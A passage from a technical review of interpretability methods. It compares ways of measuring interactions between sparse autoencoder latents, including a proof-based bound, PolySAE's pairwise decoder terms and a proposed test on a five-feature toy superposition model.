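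But two features can share a neuron without interacting. For example, suppose a neuron outputs ReLU(f₁ + f₂), with both coefficients equal to 1. The outputs for the four coalitions are 0, 1, 1 and 2, so the interaction is zero. The proof-based measure still counts one latent's input of 1 as interaction, because it doesn't depend on whether the neuron crosses its kink. The measure is better understood as a limit on how much interaction could occur.

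The study compared its measure with Shapley-Taylor indices computed at each neuron and found that removing latents according to either gave similar results. The penalty also moved Shapley-Taylor credit from pairs to single latents. The proof-based measure takes time proportional to the number of latents, so it could serve as a quick filter before an exact calculation. It covers only the layers of neurons, not attention or normalisation. The proof is also too loose to give a useful bound for the whole model.

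Latents with high scores for each other tend to be related in meaning. The study used the measure to group the 1,536 latents into 73 clusters, then gave GPT-4o descriptions of some members of a cluster and asked it to pick another member from five candidates. GPT-4o was right 66% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. This supports using the measure to explore a dictionary, but related latents could share neurons without having any joint effect on the output.

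### Products of latents in the decoder

The interactions so far arise after the latents have been added together. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, instead build interactions into the reconstruction. Their decoder adds a vector for each pair of active latents, scaled by the product of the two coefficients, and similar vectors for trios. For two latents, leaving out constants and squares, the rebuilt activation is

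h = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₁z₂c,

where c is the vector for the pair. The aim is to represent "Starbucks" as a combination of a "star" latent and a "coffee" latent, without a separate latent for the company.

Such a product can create an interaction even when the output is linear. Suppose d₁, d₂ and c are perpendicular and have length 1, both coefficients are 1, and the output is c · h, which equals 1. Neither latent produces anything alone and the pair produces 1, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. An ordinary autoencoder could rebuild the same vector with a third latent for "Starbucks" whose direction is c. That latent would then have a Shapley value of 1 and the other two would have 0, with no interaction, even though the activation, the network and the output are the same.

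Differentiating the output G(h) with respect to both coefficients separates the two sources of interaction:

∂²F/∂z₁∂z₂ = (d₁ + z₂c)ᵀ H (d₂ + z₁c) + c · ∇G(h)

The first term comes from the curvature of the later layers and is zero when they are linear. The second comes from the product in the decoder. An integrated Hessian computed on PolySAE latents would mix the two unless the researcher recorded them separately.

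Koromilas and colleagues trained PolySAE on GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384 latents each. Classifying texts with the best single latent gave an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) about 8 points higher on average than with ordinary autoencoders. This suggests that PolySAE's latents are cleaner, but it is weak evidence that the activations themselves contain products, because reconstruction did not improve. PolySAE's reconstruction error was higher in seven of 12 comparisons, equal in two and lower in three.

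The strength of a learned interaction was almost uncorrelated (0.06) with how often the two latents were active together, so the pair terms don't simply reflect which pairs are common. GPT-4o-mini rated 12% of 70,000 pairs as highly interpretable combinations of their two latents. Neither result measures effects on the network's output.

A steering test on GPT-2 small comes closer. Koromilas and colleagues added the directions of two latents to the activations and checked how highly the model ranked a word for their combination. Steering improved the rank in 230 of 324 trials. In one case, adding "Canada" and "oil" led the model to write about the Keystone XL pipeline. But they added only d₁ + d₂ and left out the product vector c, so the test shows that PolySAE learns useful single directions, but not whether the later layers use the products.

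### A test with five features in two dimensions

None of these studies compares Shapley values, integrated Hessians and exact removal on features known to be in superposition. Language models are poorly suited to this comparison because nobody knows their true features. The toy network that Elhage and colleagues trained to store five features in two dimensions avoids this problem. Five features form only 32 coalitions, so a laptop can run all of them for thousands of inputs.

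The network compresses the five coefficients into a two-dimensional vector and then tries to restore them. Its directions form a pentagon, so each feature overlaps by 0.31 with its two neighbours and by −0.81 with the other two. With idealised weights, the output that restores feature 1 is

y = ReLU(f₁ + 0.31(f₂ + f₅) − 0.81(f₃ + f₄) − 0.31).

The bias of −0.31 stops a single neighbour from activating the output when feature 1 is absent.

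Suppose only features 1 and 2 are on, each with a coefficient of 1. Feature 1 alone produces 0.69, feature 2 alone produces 0, and together they produce 1. The methods give the following results when the baseline sets the coefficients to zero and leaves the bias in place.

| Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact removal | 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Shapley value and interaction index | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
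| Integrated gradients and integrated Hessians | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

The last row is the limit as softplus approaches ReLU, and its pair value combines both off-diagonal cells.

The differences are larger when all five features are on. Their directions then cancel, so the activation vector is zero and the output is 0, as at the baseline. Removing feature 3 or 4 raises the output to 0.5, while removing any other single feature leaves it at 0. The Shapley values are about 0.35 for feature 1, 0.08 for each of its neighbours and −0.26 for features 3 and 4. Integrated gradients gives every feature zero because the activation vector stays at zero along the path. If each feature is on in a tenth of inputs, this case occurs once in 100,000 inputs, so the test should report results for typical inputs separately from dense ones.

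A comparison also needs a way to score the methods. One option is, for each of the 32 coalitions, to add up the values a method assigns to the coalition's features and pairs and compare the sum with the measured output. This favors Shapley-based methods, which use the same coalitions, so the test should also score predictions for partly reduced coefficients, such as every feature at half strength.

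Unlike language models, the toy network allows a further check, because it only has to copy its inputs and so every interaction in it is interference. As a control, a researcher could train it on features that are active most of the time. It then keeps two features with perpendicular directions, and a good method should find no interaction between them. A researcher could also train a sparse autoencoder on the two-dimensional activations and repeat the test with its latents as players. Any further loss of accuracy would come from the estimated features instead of the attribution method.
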